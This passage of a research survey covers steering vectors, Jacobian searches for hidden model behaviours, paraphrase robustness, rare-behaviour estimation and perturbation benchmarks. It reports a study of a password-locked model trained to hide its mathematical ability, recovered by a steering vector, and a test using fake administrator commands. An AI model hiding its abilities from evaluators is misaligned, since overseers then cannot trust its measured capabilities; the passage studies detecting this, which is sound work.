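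The quadratic version also uses second derivatives, which can separate features that overlap moderately if the model's response to them is curved. The exponential version uses derivatives of every order. Its training procedure repeatedly makes all the candidate directions perpendicular, replaces each with the gradient of its effect, and rescales it to length one. The final directions can overlap because the replacement comes after the step that makes them perpendicular. On a model with 7 billion parameters and one prompt, the exponential version learned 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single high-end GPU.

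Mack and Turner also replaced trial and error with a rule for choosing R. They increased the step size in random directions until the part of the response that the Jacobian fails to predict reached a fixed proportion of the part it does predict. In effect, they chose the step size at which the first-order approximation begins to fail. They reported that the same proportion worked across several models.

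To compare the versions, they measured how strongly the best vector from each shifted one behaviour on new prompts, across ten random splits of the data. The exponential version did best, followed by the quadratic one. Among the linear versions, a rough approximation based on a random projection beat the exact Jacobian, which suggests that strictly perpendicular directions contributed to the weaker results. The comparison covers only one behaviour and one score, so the ranking may not hold for others.

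The number of layers a Jacobian spans does not seem to be another reason why Jacobians do poorly. Mack and Turner noted that an earlier study with disappointing results had used only the Jacobians between neighbouring layers, but one of its researchers replied that using Jacobians from each layer to the final layer had not changed the results much.

They also tested a model that its developers had trained to hide its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. In an early result from the new algorithm, Mack reported that one vector raised accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 3% to 23% without the password. This test is useful because the hidden ability is known to exist, and the score measures how much of it the search recovers. The models in both projects date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the figures provide little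 evidence about the most capable current systems.

Later work has used newer models, though not always to search for unknown behaviours. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), which studies Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, uses the "detached" Jacobian for steering. The method takes the Jacobian for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of a new phrase such as "Here is a painting of the", and adds the scaled result to an intermediate layer. The model then mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in its continuation, even where it fits poorly. This requires only one Jacobian per concept, but the experimenter must choose the concept in advance.

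### Many vectors for one behaviour

Other vectors usually have the same effect as a learned one. *Deep Causal Transcoding* cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), who found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write computer code, even when the prompt had nothing to do with programming.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such duplicates. The Jacobian from activations to logits has a large null space, the set of directions in which a small step leaves the output unchanged. Adding any of these to a steering vector produces a different vector with the same effect. In experiments on five traits and two model families, adding perpendicular changes to steering vectors made no detectable difference to their effect on behaviour. So if adding a vector makes the text more formal, for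 instance, that doesn't show that the vector is the model's own representation of formality.

Mack and Turner fix the vector's length, which removes part of this ambiguity. To first order, a component in the null space uses up some of that length without adding to the change, so the best vector has no such component. Fixing the length doesn't remove the duplicates that come from separate local maxima. A null direction can also have an effect at longer steps, as in the toy model with "quiet" and "busy".

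### Training on shifts that stand for paraphrases

Learned shifts can also be used in training. Fu and Barez (2025) did this in *Same Question, Different Words* to make models less sensitive to how users phrase questions. They started from RobustAlpaca, which has 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. For Llama-2-13b-chat, they recorded the internal vector at each question's last token after layer 20 of 40 and used a separate model to score the answers.

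The paraphrase with the worst answer tended to lie further from the original question than two paraphrases typically lie from each other. Its distance from the original also had a modest rank correlation, 0.36, with the drop in quality. The comparison of distances is limited evidence because GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, so they may resemble one another in style more than they resemble the original. Comparing the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with those of the other nine would show more clearly whether paraphrases further from the original get worse answers.

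Ordinary latent adversarial training looks for the most damaging internal shift below a certain length, then trains the model to answer well despite it. A limit on length doesn't ensure that the shift preserves the question's meaning. Fu and Barez therefore limited the shift's effect instead. Their inner loop looks for the longest shift δ that satisfies

|loss with δ − loss without δ| ≤ ε,

where the loss measures how improbable the model finds a reference answer. If the original loss is 1.20 and ε is 0.05, δ can be any length as long as the loss stays between 1.15 and 1.25. The reasoning is that a true paraphrase should leave the right answer about as likely as before. To enforce the limit, the program adds a penalty for exceeding it and raises the penalty for as long as the loss is too far from its original value.

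The outer loop then holds δ fixed and adjusts the model's weights to make the reference answer more probable with δ applied. Some training examples skip both loops and are used for ordinary fine-tuning. After training, the model runs normally, without any shift or extra computation.

This search is almost the reverse of Mack and Turner's, which fixes the vector's length and looks for the greatest effect. Fu and Barez cap the effect and look for the greatest length, which favours directions that have little effect on the answer. The cap is also a weak test of whether the input keeps its meaning. The loss is a single number, so to first order, keeping it constant rules out only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fu and Barez found that δ grew steadily during the inner loop whether ε was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, so its length seems to have depended more on the number of steps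 than on the cap. The resulting point may well be one that no paraphrase produces.

The final test used real paraphrases rather than shifts in embedding space. GPT-4o-mini judged how likely each model's answer to a paraphrase was to be better than GPT-4's answer to the original question. The worst-case win rate is the lowest result for each question across its paraphrases, averaged over all questions.

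| Training method | Llama-3-8B, worst case | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst case | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 15.39% | 0.01% | 12.62% |
| Adding paraphrases to the data | 1.77% | 13.75% | 1.64% | 12.38% |
| Rewarding consistent answers | 3.09% | 11.64% | 1.00% | 10.50% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.04% | 14.98% | 1.38% | 12.06% |
| Fu and Barez's method | 1.99% | 15.48% | 1.59% | 14.05% |

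The method has the best average for both models but not the best worst case for either. Its worst-case gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 0.55 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.58 for Mistral-7B. On 100 questions, one point equals a single question changing from a certain loss to a certain win. The gain was larger for Llama-2-13b, whose worst case rose from 0.04% to 4.01%, but that test used only 40 questions. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate on the original wording fell from 15.06% to 12.56%.

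Even these small gains are uncertain. In a separate experiment on which parts of the method matter, Fu and Barez report a worst-case win rate of 4.98% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 1.99% in the main results. They don't explain this difference, which is more than five times the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning. In the same experiment, removing the limit on the loss lowered the worst-case win rate from 4.98% to 1.56%. This is the best evidence that the limit is useful, but it is uncertain for the same reason.

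The clearest improvement came after further training on human-style preferences between answers. Llama-3-8B then had an average win rate of 31.53% with the method and 24.61% without it, though its worst-case win rate hardly differed (5.12% against 4.83%). Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests changed little. Training on internal shifts may improve typical answers to paraphrased questions, but these results don't establish that it protects against the worst phrasing.

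### From existence to frequency

Searches can also find harmful inputs that a user could supply, so the objection that no real input leads to the tested point doesn't apply to them. *Induced Numerical Instability* reports that very small changes to an image, chosen to raise numerical error, markedly worsened the answers of three models that accept images and text (LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Idefics3-8B and SmolVLM-2B). An optimiser selected these changes, so the result doesn't show that ordinary photographs often contain them.

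Finding a behaviour by search reveals little about how often users would trigger it, as the planted arithmetic behaviours show. If the trigger were a pair of zeros and users chose both numbers evenly from 0 to 9, one problem in 100 would set it off. If the trigger were a specific 20-digit number, ordinary users would almost never type it. The search could return the same vector in both cases, because the vector makes the model produce the behaviour without the trigger. A failed search doesn't rule the behaviour out, because the optimiser may have settled on other local maxima.

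To estimate how often real prompts lead to a behaviour, it is more reliable to define the behaviour by the model's output than by a learned direction in its activations. Many directions can produce the same behaviour. If there are hundreds, counting the prompts whose activations lie far along one of them could miss most of the prompts that lead to the behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has studied how to do this for behaviours too rare to observe by chance. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task with three ingredients: a model M, a probability distribution D over inputs, and a test C that answers yes or no for any output. The quantity to estimate is

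Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

A directional search supplies the model and perhaps the test, but not D, and how often the behaviour occurs is undefined without D.

Even with all three, simple sampling soon becomes impractical. If the behaviour occurs once in ten million inputs, 65,536 runs have less than a 1% chance of producing an example. ARC compared two families of methods that do better.

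Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the behaviour is more common, and corrects for the change. Suppose that a model behaves oddly when, and only when, the prompt contains a rare word that appears in one prompt in a million. The experimenter samples prompts from a distribution in which the word appears in one prompt in ten, and weights each hit by 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. A thousand samples give about 100 hits, so the estimated rate is about 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million.

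Nobody knows the word in advance. One of ARC's methods uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the logit of the target output, then makes the helpful tokens more common. It treats positions independently, so it misses cases that depend on combinations, such as two identical tokens in a row. The other method takes a random walk through complete inputs and favours those that give the target a high logit, so it can find such combinations.

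Activation extrapolation needs no example of the behaviour. The simplest version subtracts the highest logit from the target token's logit on ordinary inputs. If this gap averages −8 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to be four standard deviations above its average for the target token to have the highest logit. If the gap is normally distributed, the chance of that is about 3 in 100,000. A more elaborate version splits each final internal vector into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, and assumes that the two vary independently. It then combines every part with every remainder, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

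ARC tested all four methods on language models with one, two and four layers and on eight input distributions, such as random English words and strings of hexadecimal digits. For each distribution, the researchers picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about as much computation as 65,000 model runs, and obtained the true probabilities by running the models on far more samples.

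Both kinds of importance sampling did better than the method that recombines vectors. That method did better than the normal-distribution method, which barely improved on always giving the same well-chosen estimate. The gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, which ARC attributes to larger models being less linear. These results probably overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because ARC adjusted their raw estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, partly to deal with the many estimates of zero.

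The experiments are also much simpler than the problem they are meant to help solve. The tokens in each input were independent, unlike words in real prompts, and the behaviour was always a single token chosen by greedy decoding. ARC points out that a filter could easily block one unwanted token, whereas worrying behaviours usually involve long outputs or actions. For larger models, even checking an estimate is hard, because confirming a rate of one in a billion by sampling takes billions of runs.

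Extrapolation did worse in these tests, but ARC gives a case where it would have the advantage. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse, no search would find an input that produces a particular code. But anyone can estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random, even without showing that such an input exists.

ARC also compares its methods with latent adversarial training, which in a sense models activations as real activations plus random noise. Under the same assumption, an experimenter could assign a probability to a learned steering vector, but it would be the probability of a particular pattern of noise. To estimate how often users trigger the behaviour, the experimenter would still need a distribution of the prompts users write.

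## Whether internal sensitivity predicts failures on reworded questions

People ask the same question in different words, so if measurements inside a model reveal weaknesses that matter to users, they should help predict which wordings the model gets wrong. Hu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (October 2026). They ranked reworded exam questions by risk of failure with high accuracy, using the model's confidence in its original answer and the growth of an internal difference through a few late layers. A first-order forecast from the middle of the network did worse than confidence alone.

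### Three measurements of risk

The main experiment used 500 MMLU questions, each in its original form and in six rewritten versions. Two of the six rebuild sentences around "it was … that" and "what … was", and another adds a red herring. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B answered by choosing one of four letters. For each model, Hu and colleagues kept only the questions it got right in their original form, and counted a rewrite as a failure if the model answered it incorrectly.

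Their risk score combines three measurements:

- The clean margin is the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit of any wrong letter, on the original question.
- The incoming difference is the distance between the two versions' residual stream vectors at the last position, at the start of a short stretch of layers.
- The growth is the same distance at the end of the stretch, divided by the distance at the start.

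The stretch runs from layer 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen and from layer 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma. If the vectors are 60 apart at the start and 96 apart at the end, the growth is 96/60, or 1.6. A smaller clean margin, a larger incoming difference and stronger growth each raise the score.

They judged the score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They fitted the score on five types of rewrite and tested it on the sixth, using questions that were not in the fitting data.

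| Model | Questions right in original form | Rewrites | Failures | AUROC, clean margin alone | AUROC, all three measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 399 | 2,394 | 193 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 428 | 2,568 | 185 | 0.787 | 0.910 |

In Qwen, the clean margin alone provides about four fifths of the improvement over guessing. It requires only the model's output on the original question, so it can't explain why one rewrite of that question fails and another succeeds. In 625 pairs of rewrites from Qwen, each with one failure and one success on the same question, the failing rewrite had the larger incoming difference in 68% of pairs and the stronger growth in 78%. Adding the two measurements identified the failing rewrite in 81%.

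A high AUROC still allows many false alarms when failures are rare. If a threshold flagged 90% of Qwen's failures and 10% of its successes, it would flag about 174 failures and 220 successes, so more than half of the warnings would be false.

Hu and colleagues also chose the range of layers using the same questions, which may inflate the score slightly. An AI-assisted check of 100 questions rejected 39 of the 100 red herrings and every rewrite of three other types, including both types that rebuild sentences, because they might change the task. Some of the "failures" may therefore be reasonable answers to altered questions. Hu and colleagues describe the check's labels as preliminary, but the AUROC was about the same for the rewrites that passed (0.953) and those that were rejected (0.961).

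The score transferred less well to ReClor, a collection of reading questions that require logical reasoning. It predicted a failure rate of 10%, but Qwen failed on only 15 of 604 rewrites (2.5%). The clean margin alone scored 0.956, higher than the 0.926 for all three measurements together. A version that replaced growth with the distance at the end of the stretch reached 0.978, but Hu and colleagues devised it for Qwen after seeing the first result. With only 15 failures, these differences are all uncertain.

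The score is also not useful as an early warning. Computing it requires the correct answer, the original wording, and running the reworded question through 54 of Qwen's 64 layers. Running the remaining ten layers would give the model's answer directly. Hu and colleagues present their measurements as diagnostics, and the measurements are mainly useful for showing where a harmful difference develops.

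### A first-order forecast from the middle of the network

Before they turned to growth, Hu and colleagues tried a forecast closely related to the formula for the distance to a changed token. Let mⱼ be the correct option's lead over wrong option j on the original question, gⱼ the gradient of this lead with respect to the vector at layer 32 of Qwen, and δ the difference that the rewording makes to that vector. To first order, the lead on the reworded question is

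mⱼ + gⱼ·δ.

The model is predicted to fail on the reworded question if the correct answer's predicted lead over any wrong option is negative, which happens when the ratio −gⱼ·δ/mⱼ exceeds 1. For instance, if the original lead is 4 and the rewording is predicted to lower it by 1, the ratio is 0.25 and the answer should stay correct.

The largest ratio had an AUROC of only 0.683 as a risk score, compared with 0.869 for the clean margin alone. The ratio's denominator already includes the margin, so adding the gradient made a good predictor worse. The ratio also failed almost completely as a yes-or-no forecast. It exceeded 1 for about one rewrite in the whole experiment (0.25% of one type and none of the other five), while 193 rewrites actually failed. The size of the difference at layer 32 didn't help either, with an AUROC of 0.462. Fu and Barez also used a middle layer when they found a modest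 correlation between a paraphrase's distance and its drop in quality.

This result is not evidence against first-order theory in general, because the theory assumes small steps and rewording a question is not a small step. The difference then passes through 32 more layers, where attention brings in information from earlier positions, whose text has also changed. The forecast uses only the last position, so it misses the changes at earlier positions.

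First-order forecasts worked better near the output. For each of 601 pairs of original and reworded ReClor questions, Hu and colleagues ran the model on the original question but replaced the vector at the last position after layer 54 with the one from the reworded question. They then measured the change in the correct option's lead over its closest rival.

| Quantity | Average size, in logits |
|---|---|
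| Effect of rewording the whole question | 1.15 |
| Effect of replacing the one vector | 0.90 |
| Error of the first-order forecast for the replacement | 0.18 |
| Error when the forecast follows the gradient along the line | 0.13 |
| Gap between the replacement and the full rewording | 0.39 |

The forecast in the fourth row is in effect a directional sweep. Hu and colleagues computed the gradient at up to 17 points on the line between the two vectors and added up the predicted changes. In exact arithmetic, this sum would approach the true effect as the points get closer together. Using more points barely changed the result, so the remaining error probably comes from bfloat16 rounding.

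The gap in the last row matters more for sweeps. It is about a third as large as the effect of the rewording itself, and a finer sweep along the same line cannot close it, because the other positions still hold vectors from the original wording. A sweep at one position can therefore be accurate along its own line and still give a wrong estimate of the reworded text's effect.

### Length and direction

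Hu and colleagues also took 187 failing rewrites from the MMLU experiment and swept Qwen's last-position vector after layer 54 towards its value on the original wording.

| Share of the way to the original | Average gain in margin | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11 | 17.6% |
| 50% | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 75% | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 100% | 4.79 | 80.7% |

The average margin rises almost in a straight line, without the plateaus seen in sweeps from early layers. This fits the finding that plateaus build up over many layers, since only ten layers remain here. However, an average could hide jumps in individual questions. The direction of the step also mattered. On 72 of the failures, a step halfway towards the original repaired 51.4%, while random steps of the same length repaired 2.8%.

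The growth measurement cannot reflect this, because it uses only lengths. Hu and colleagues therefore split the difference at the end of the stretch into a part along the incoming difference and a part across it, at right angles:

δ_out = (1 + q)·δ_in + r.

Here q is the relative change along the incoming difference and r is the part across it. If ρ is the length of r divided by the length of δ_in, the growth G satisfies

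G² = (1 + q)² + ρ².

Suppose the incoming difference has length 10, and the layers shrink the part along it to 9 and add a perpendicular part, r, of length 12. The new length is √(81 + 144) = 15, so the difference has grown by a factor of 1.5. Reversing r would leave the growth at 1.5 but, to first order, flip the sign of any effect r has on the margin. Two rewrites can therefore have the same risk score even if r raises the margin for one and lowers it for the other.

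In Qwen, growth was larger for failing rewrites than for successful rewrites of the same question, and the part across the incoming difference, r, made up 87% of the gap in G². To test whether the direction of r matters, Hu and colleagues paired failing and successful rewrites of the same question and swapped their directions for r, keeping every length in the split the same. This repaired 33 of 44 failures (75%) and made 34% of the successful answers wrong. Matched random directions repaired about 39% of failures and made about 1% of the successful answers wrong. The direction therefore carries information beyond the lengths. The repairs from random directions also suggest that many failures can be fixed by removing the harmful direction, without substituting a helpful one.

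Results from Gemma gave some evidence that the directions from reworded questions back to the original wording share structure. Across 48 rewrites, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 within a type of rewrite and 0.34 between types. The similarity of unrelated directions in Gemma's 5,376 dimensions would typically be within about 0.014 of zero. But the shared component did not work as a general correction. Hu and colleagues compared corrections borrowed from other questions with mirror images that brought the vector equally close to the original. The mirror images reduced the later internal difference more in 38 of 48 cases.

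### Repairs and the order of the options

The most specific repairs targeted the output of one attention component, in layer 54 of Qwen. Hu and colleagues added the difference between its outputs on the original and reworded questions. Across all ReClor rewrites, this did not clearly help on average, partly because some rewrites help the model and the edit undoes that. They then restricted the test to failures, fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 250 new questions. The edit repaired 13 of 27 failures, while random directions of the same length repaired none in 108 trials.

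A correction could work simply by pushing the model towards the letter of the right answer. To check this, they presented the options in four orders and computed a new correction for each. They found 37 failures among the questions the model got right in all four orders before rewording.

| Direction added | Repairs |
|---|---|
| The question's own correction, in the same order | 16 of 37 |
| A correction from another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 |
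| A correction from a question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

The last three rows have four trials per failure, and all the edits are matched in length. A question's own correction did much better than a correction that shared only the letter, so most of its benefit is specific to the question.

The 37 failures came from 32 rewrites. Of these rewrites, 28 failed in only one order, three in two, one in three and none in all four. A rewording that made the question incomprehensible to the model should cause failures in every order. When a rewrite fails in only one, it seems more likely that the rewording had a small effect on a question where the model was already close to choosing a different answer. The model's preference for certain letters or positions could then determine which answer it chose.

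These experiments did not identify a universal bad direction. Hu and colleagues recomputed each correction for the current order and did not test whether a direction from one order works in another. No type of rewrite had the 20 failing questions that they had set as the minimum for interpreting the results with confidence. The repair also requires the model's internal state on the original question, so a user who has only the reworded question cannot apply it.

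### Directions that stand for phrases

Users also change a request by adding a word such as "enthusiastic", which may have side effects they don't expect. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for such side effects with a method called TED ("thesaurus error detector"), which gives each phrase a direction in embedding space.

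For the phrase "enthusiastic", the program first prompts the model for an enthusiastic article. It then removes the word from the prompt and calculates the gradient of that article's log-probability with respect to the embedding of the prompt's first token, which shows how the embedding would have to change to make the article more probable. The average gradient over 100 prompts estimates the embedding change that would have the same effect as the phrase.

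Two phrases with almost the same direction should affect the text in similar ways. For Llama 3 8B, Jones and colleagues counted two directions as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.98. They then asked annotators whether they expected one phrase to make a text more like the other. If the directions are similar but three annotators all find the link unexpected, TED predicts an unwanted side effect.

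The predictions were tested on real prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 judged whether a text written with the first phrase was more like the second phrase than a text written without it. The success rate is the share of prompts for which GPT-4 judged that it was. The baseline is a set of phrase pairs that people considered unexpected, chosen without any information about the model.

| Task and model | Baseline success rate | TED success rate | TED pairs with a success rate of at least 90% |
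|---|---|---|---|
| Editing answers, Mistral 7B | 44.0% | 71.0% | 23.3% |
| Editing answers, Llama 3 8B | 43.2% | 85.6% | 56.7% |
| Writing articles and letters, Mistral 7B | 36.6% | 66.5% | 40.0% |
| Writing articles and letters, Llama 3 8B | 48.1% | 79.7% | 56.7% |

When Llama 3 wrote "enthusiastic" texts, the judge rated them more dishonest 97% of the time. In one such article, the model claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars. TED was less reliable at predicting the opposite problem, in which a phrase lacks an effect that people expect. Its average success rates for this problem were 28% to 62%, compared with 7% to 14% for the baseline.

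The judge compares two texts, so a phrase with no side effect would score up to about 50% by chance. TED's figures of 67% to 86% are well above that. But the baseline does not use the model, so comparing TED with it does not show whether gradients work better than comparing the texts that the model writes for each phrase.

TED uses gradients only to compare phrases with one another, so it doesn't have to predict how far an embedding must move before the output changes, which is where the forecast from layer 32 failed. Its successes are therefore evidence that directions in embedding space contain information about behaviour on real prompts, but not that moving an embedding along one of those directions would have the same effect as adding the phrase. The failures also differ in kind from those on the exam questions, because adding "enthusiastic" changes the request.

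### A severity ladder for text

A text-level test can also increase the strength of a change in steps, much as a sweep does. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built tests of this kind from 100 school mathematics problems, using seven types of change at five levels each. A language model wrote 5,673 candidates, and 4,473 passed automatic checks.

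For five of the types, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

score = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. If a problem of 200 characters becomes one of 300 and 150 characters match, the score is 1 − 300/500, or 0.4. Each type has its own score ranges for the five levels. Conflicting instructions instead go from a mild suggestion at level 1 to a supposed administrator's command at level 5. The levels for unanswerable questions are five different kinds, from missing information to an impossible premise, and not increasing amounts of the same thing.

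The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. For gpt-4o-mini, which got 89.3% of the originals right, the threshold is 71.4%.

| Type of change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Typos and other noise | None | None | None | 2 |
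| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | 1 | None |
| Longer context | None | None | 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Overall accuracy at level 5 was between 41% and 65%. The drop comes mainly from questions with an impossible premise, which the first three models recognised only 7% to 8% of the time and phi4-mini 47%, so the overall figure doesn't measure how models respond to heavy rewording. All four models are well behind current frontier models.

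The failures that Hu and colleagues found are compatible with the lack of a collapse under paraphrase, because a collapse point marks only where average performance breaks down. If 8% of paraphrases turned a right answer wrong, accuracy would fall by 8%, far short of the 20% that counts as a collapse.

The ladder's scale also shares a weakness with embedding distance, since the size of a change to a text doesn't determine how much its meaning changes. Replacing "more" with "fewer" changes only a few characters but can reverse a problem, while a faithful paraphrase may change most of the text. Golsefid relies on separate checks to preserve the meaning, some of them done by language models.

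### Whether an internal shift can stand for a real edit

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina and Hao, 2025) contains 800 clinical contexts with realistic edits to the patient's gender, the writing style or the format. Some edits make the language uncertain or colloquial, and others turn the case into a conversation. The dataset includes answers from four language models and three expert readings of each case. The models' treatment choices diverge from the experts' under these edits.

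The expert readings matter because a changed answer is not always an error. A patient's gender can be medically relevant, and a vague description may justify more caution. When an experimenter shifts an internal vector until the diagnosis changes, no doctor can read the shifted vector and decide whether the diagnosis should have changed.

An internal shift can simulate an edit only if it matches the direction and size of the shift the edit would cause, at every position the edit affects. Random shifts and shifts chosen to do the most damage don't meet this condition, so the share of diagnoses they flip doesn't estimate how often rewording a patient's notes would flip one. A more faithful test would record a model's activations on two versions of the same notes and move gradually from one set to the other. Even then, the gap Hu and colleagues measured suggests that a shift at one position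 would miss part of the effect.

Rewordings also have no typical direction. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 12,000 instructions using five strategies in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and embedded each whole prompt. The shifts from different strategies had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.22. How far a prompt moved was also a poor guide to how much its meaning changed. Typos and irregular spacing moved prompts furthest, by about 0.36 on average, while words that made the request less definite moved them by only about 0.07.

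Confidence may be a weaker guide in medicine than in the exam questions. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tests clinical models on rewordings that preserve the meaning, with a clinical expert auditing the selection. It reports that variation in a model's confidence was only weakly associated with changed predictions. Variation in confidence differs from the clean margin, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to check how useful the margin is in each field separately.

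### What each test finds, needs and costs

| Test | What it can find | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional sweep | How far a vector can move before the output changes | Access to internal vectors and a choice of direction | One model run per step, for each direction and prompt |
| Comparison of activations, as by Hu and colleagues | Where in the network a harmful difference grows | Access to internal vectors, original and reworded questions, correct answers | One run per version, and more for repairs |
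| Phrase directions, as by Jones and colleagues | Side effects of phrases that nobody thought to test | Gradients, a list of phrases, human expectations | 100 outputs and gradients per phrase, then tests on real prompts |
| Graded rewording, as by Golsefid | Failure rates on text that users could type | Permission to send prompts, and valid rewrites | 4,773 responses per model |

Measuring internal sensitivity requires access to a model's activations, which rules out many of the most widely used models for outside researchers. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, compared both activations and written answers when questions were reworded. They could measure activations in eight open models but not in GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they could reach only through their providers' interfaces. Developers can run internal tests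 on such models, but outside researchers usually can't.

Internal and external measurements can also rank the same model differently. Among the open models, Qwen3.5-9B's written answers changed least, but the probabilities it assigned to them changed most. Omar and colleagues conclude that these kinds of instability are independent, but opposite rankings for one model are weak evidence of that.

Text-level tests need less access to the model than sweeps do, but they require more text. Xie and colleagues generated responses to 132,000 prompts and had another model grade each one. Testers also have to check that the rewrites are valid, and more than a fifth of Golsefid's candidates failed. A sweep needs no rewrites, which makes it easy to run on a new model, but it tests points that users can't produce by typing.

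An internal measurement can help choose which rewordings to test. Hu and colleagues tried this on 241 MMLU questions that they had not used before. In each of three rounds, a program generated natural rewrites and kept the four with the highest risk scores for each question, which it rewrote in the next round. It scored 25,691 candidates without checking whether Qwen answered any of them correctly. Qwen failed on 20.0% of the final selection, compared with 2.5% of a low-risk control group. Among all the rewrites whose answers they checked, the risk score had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.740 for the clean margin.

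The eightfold difference overstates the benefit because the controls were the lowest-scoring rewrites, not a random sample. An ordinary search could also use the model's answers, by running the last ten layers and selecting rewrites by the margin on the reworded question itself. Many interfaces reveal this margin at least in part through token probabilities. Comparing the two searches with equal compute would show whether looking inside the model finds failures that a search using only its outputs would miss.
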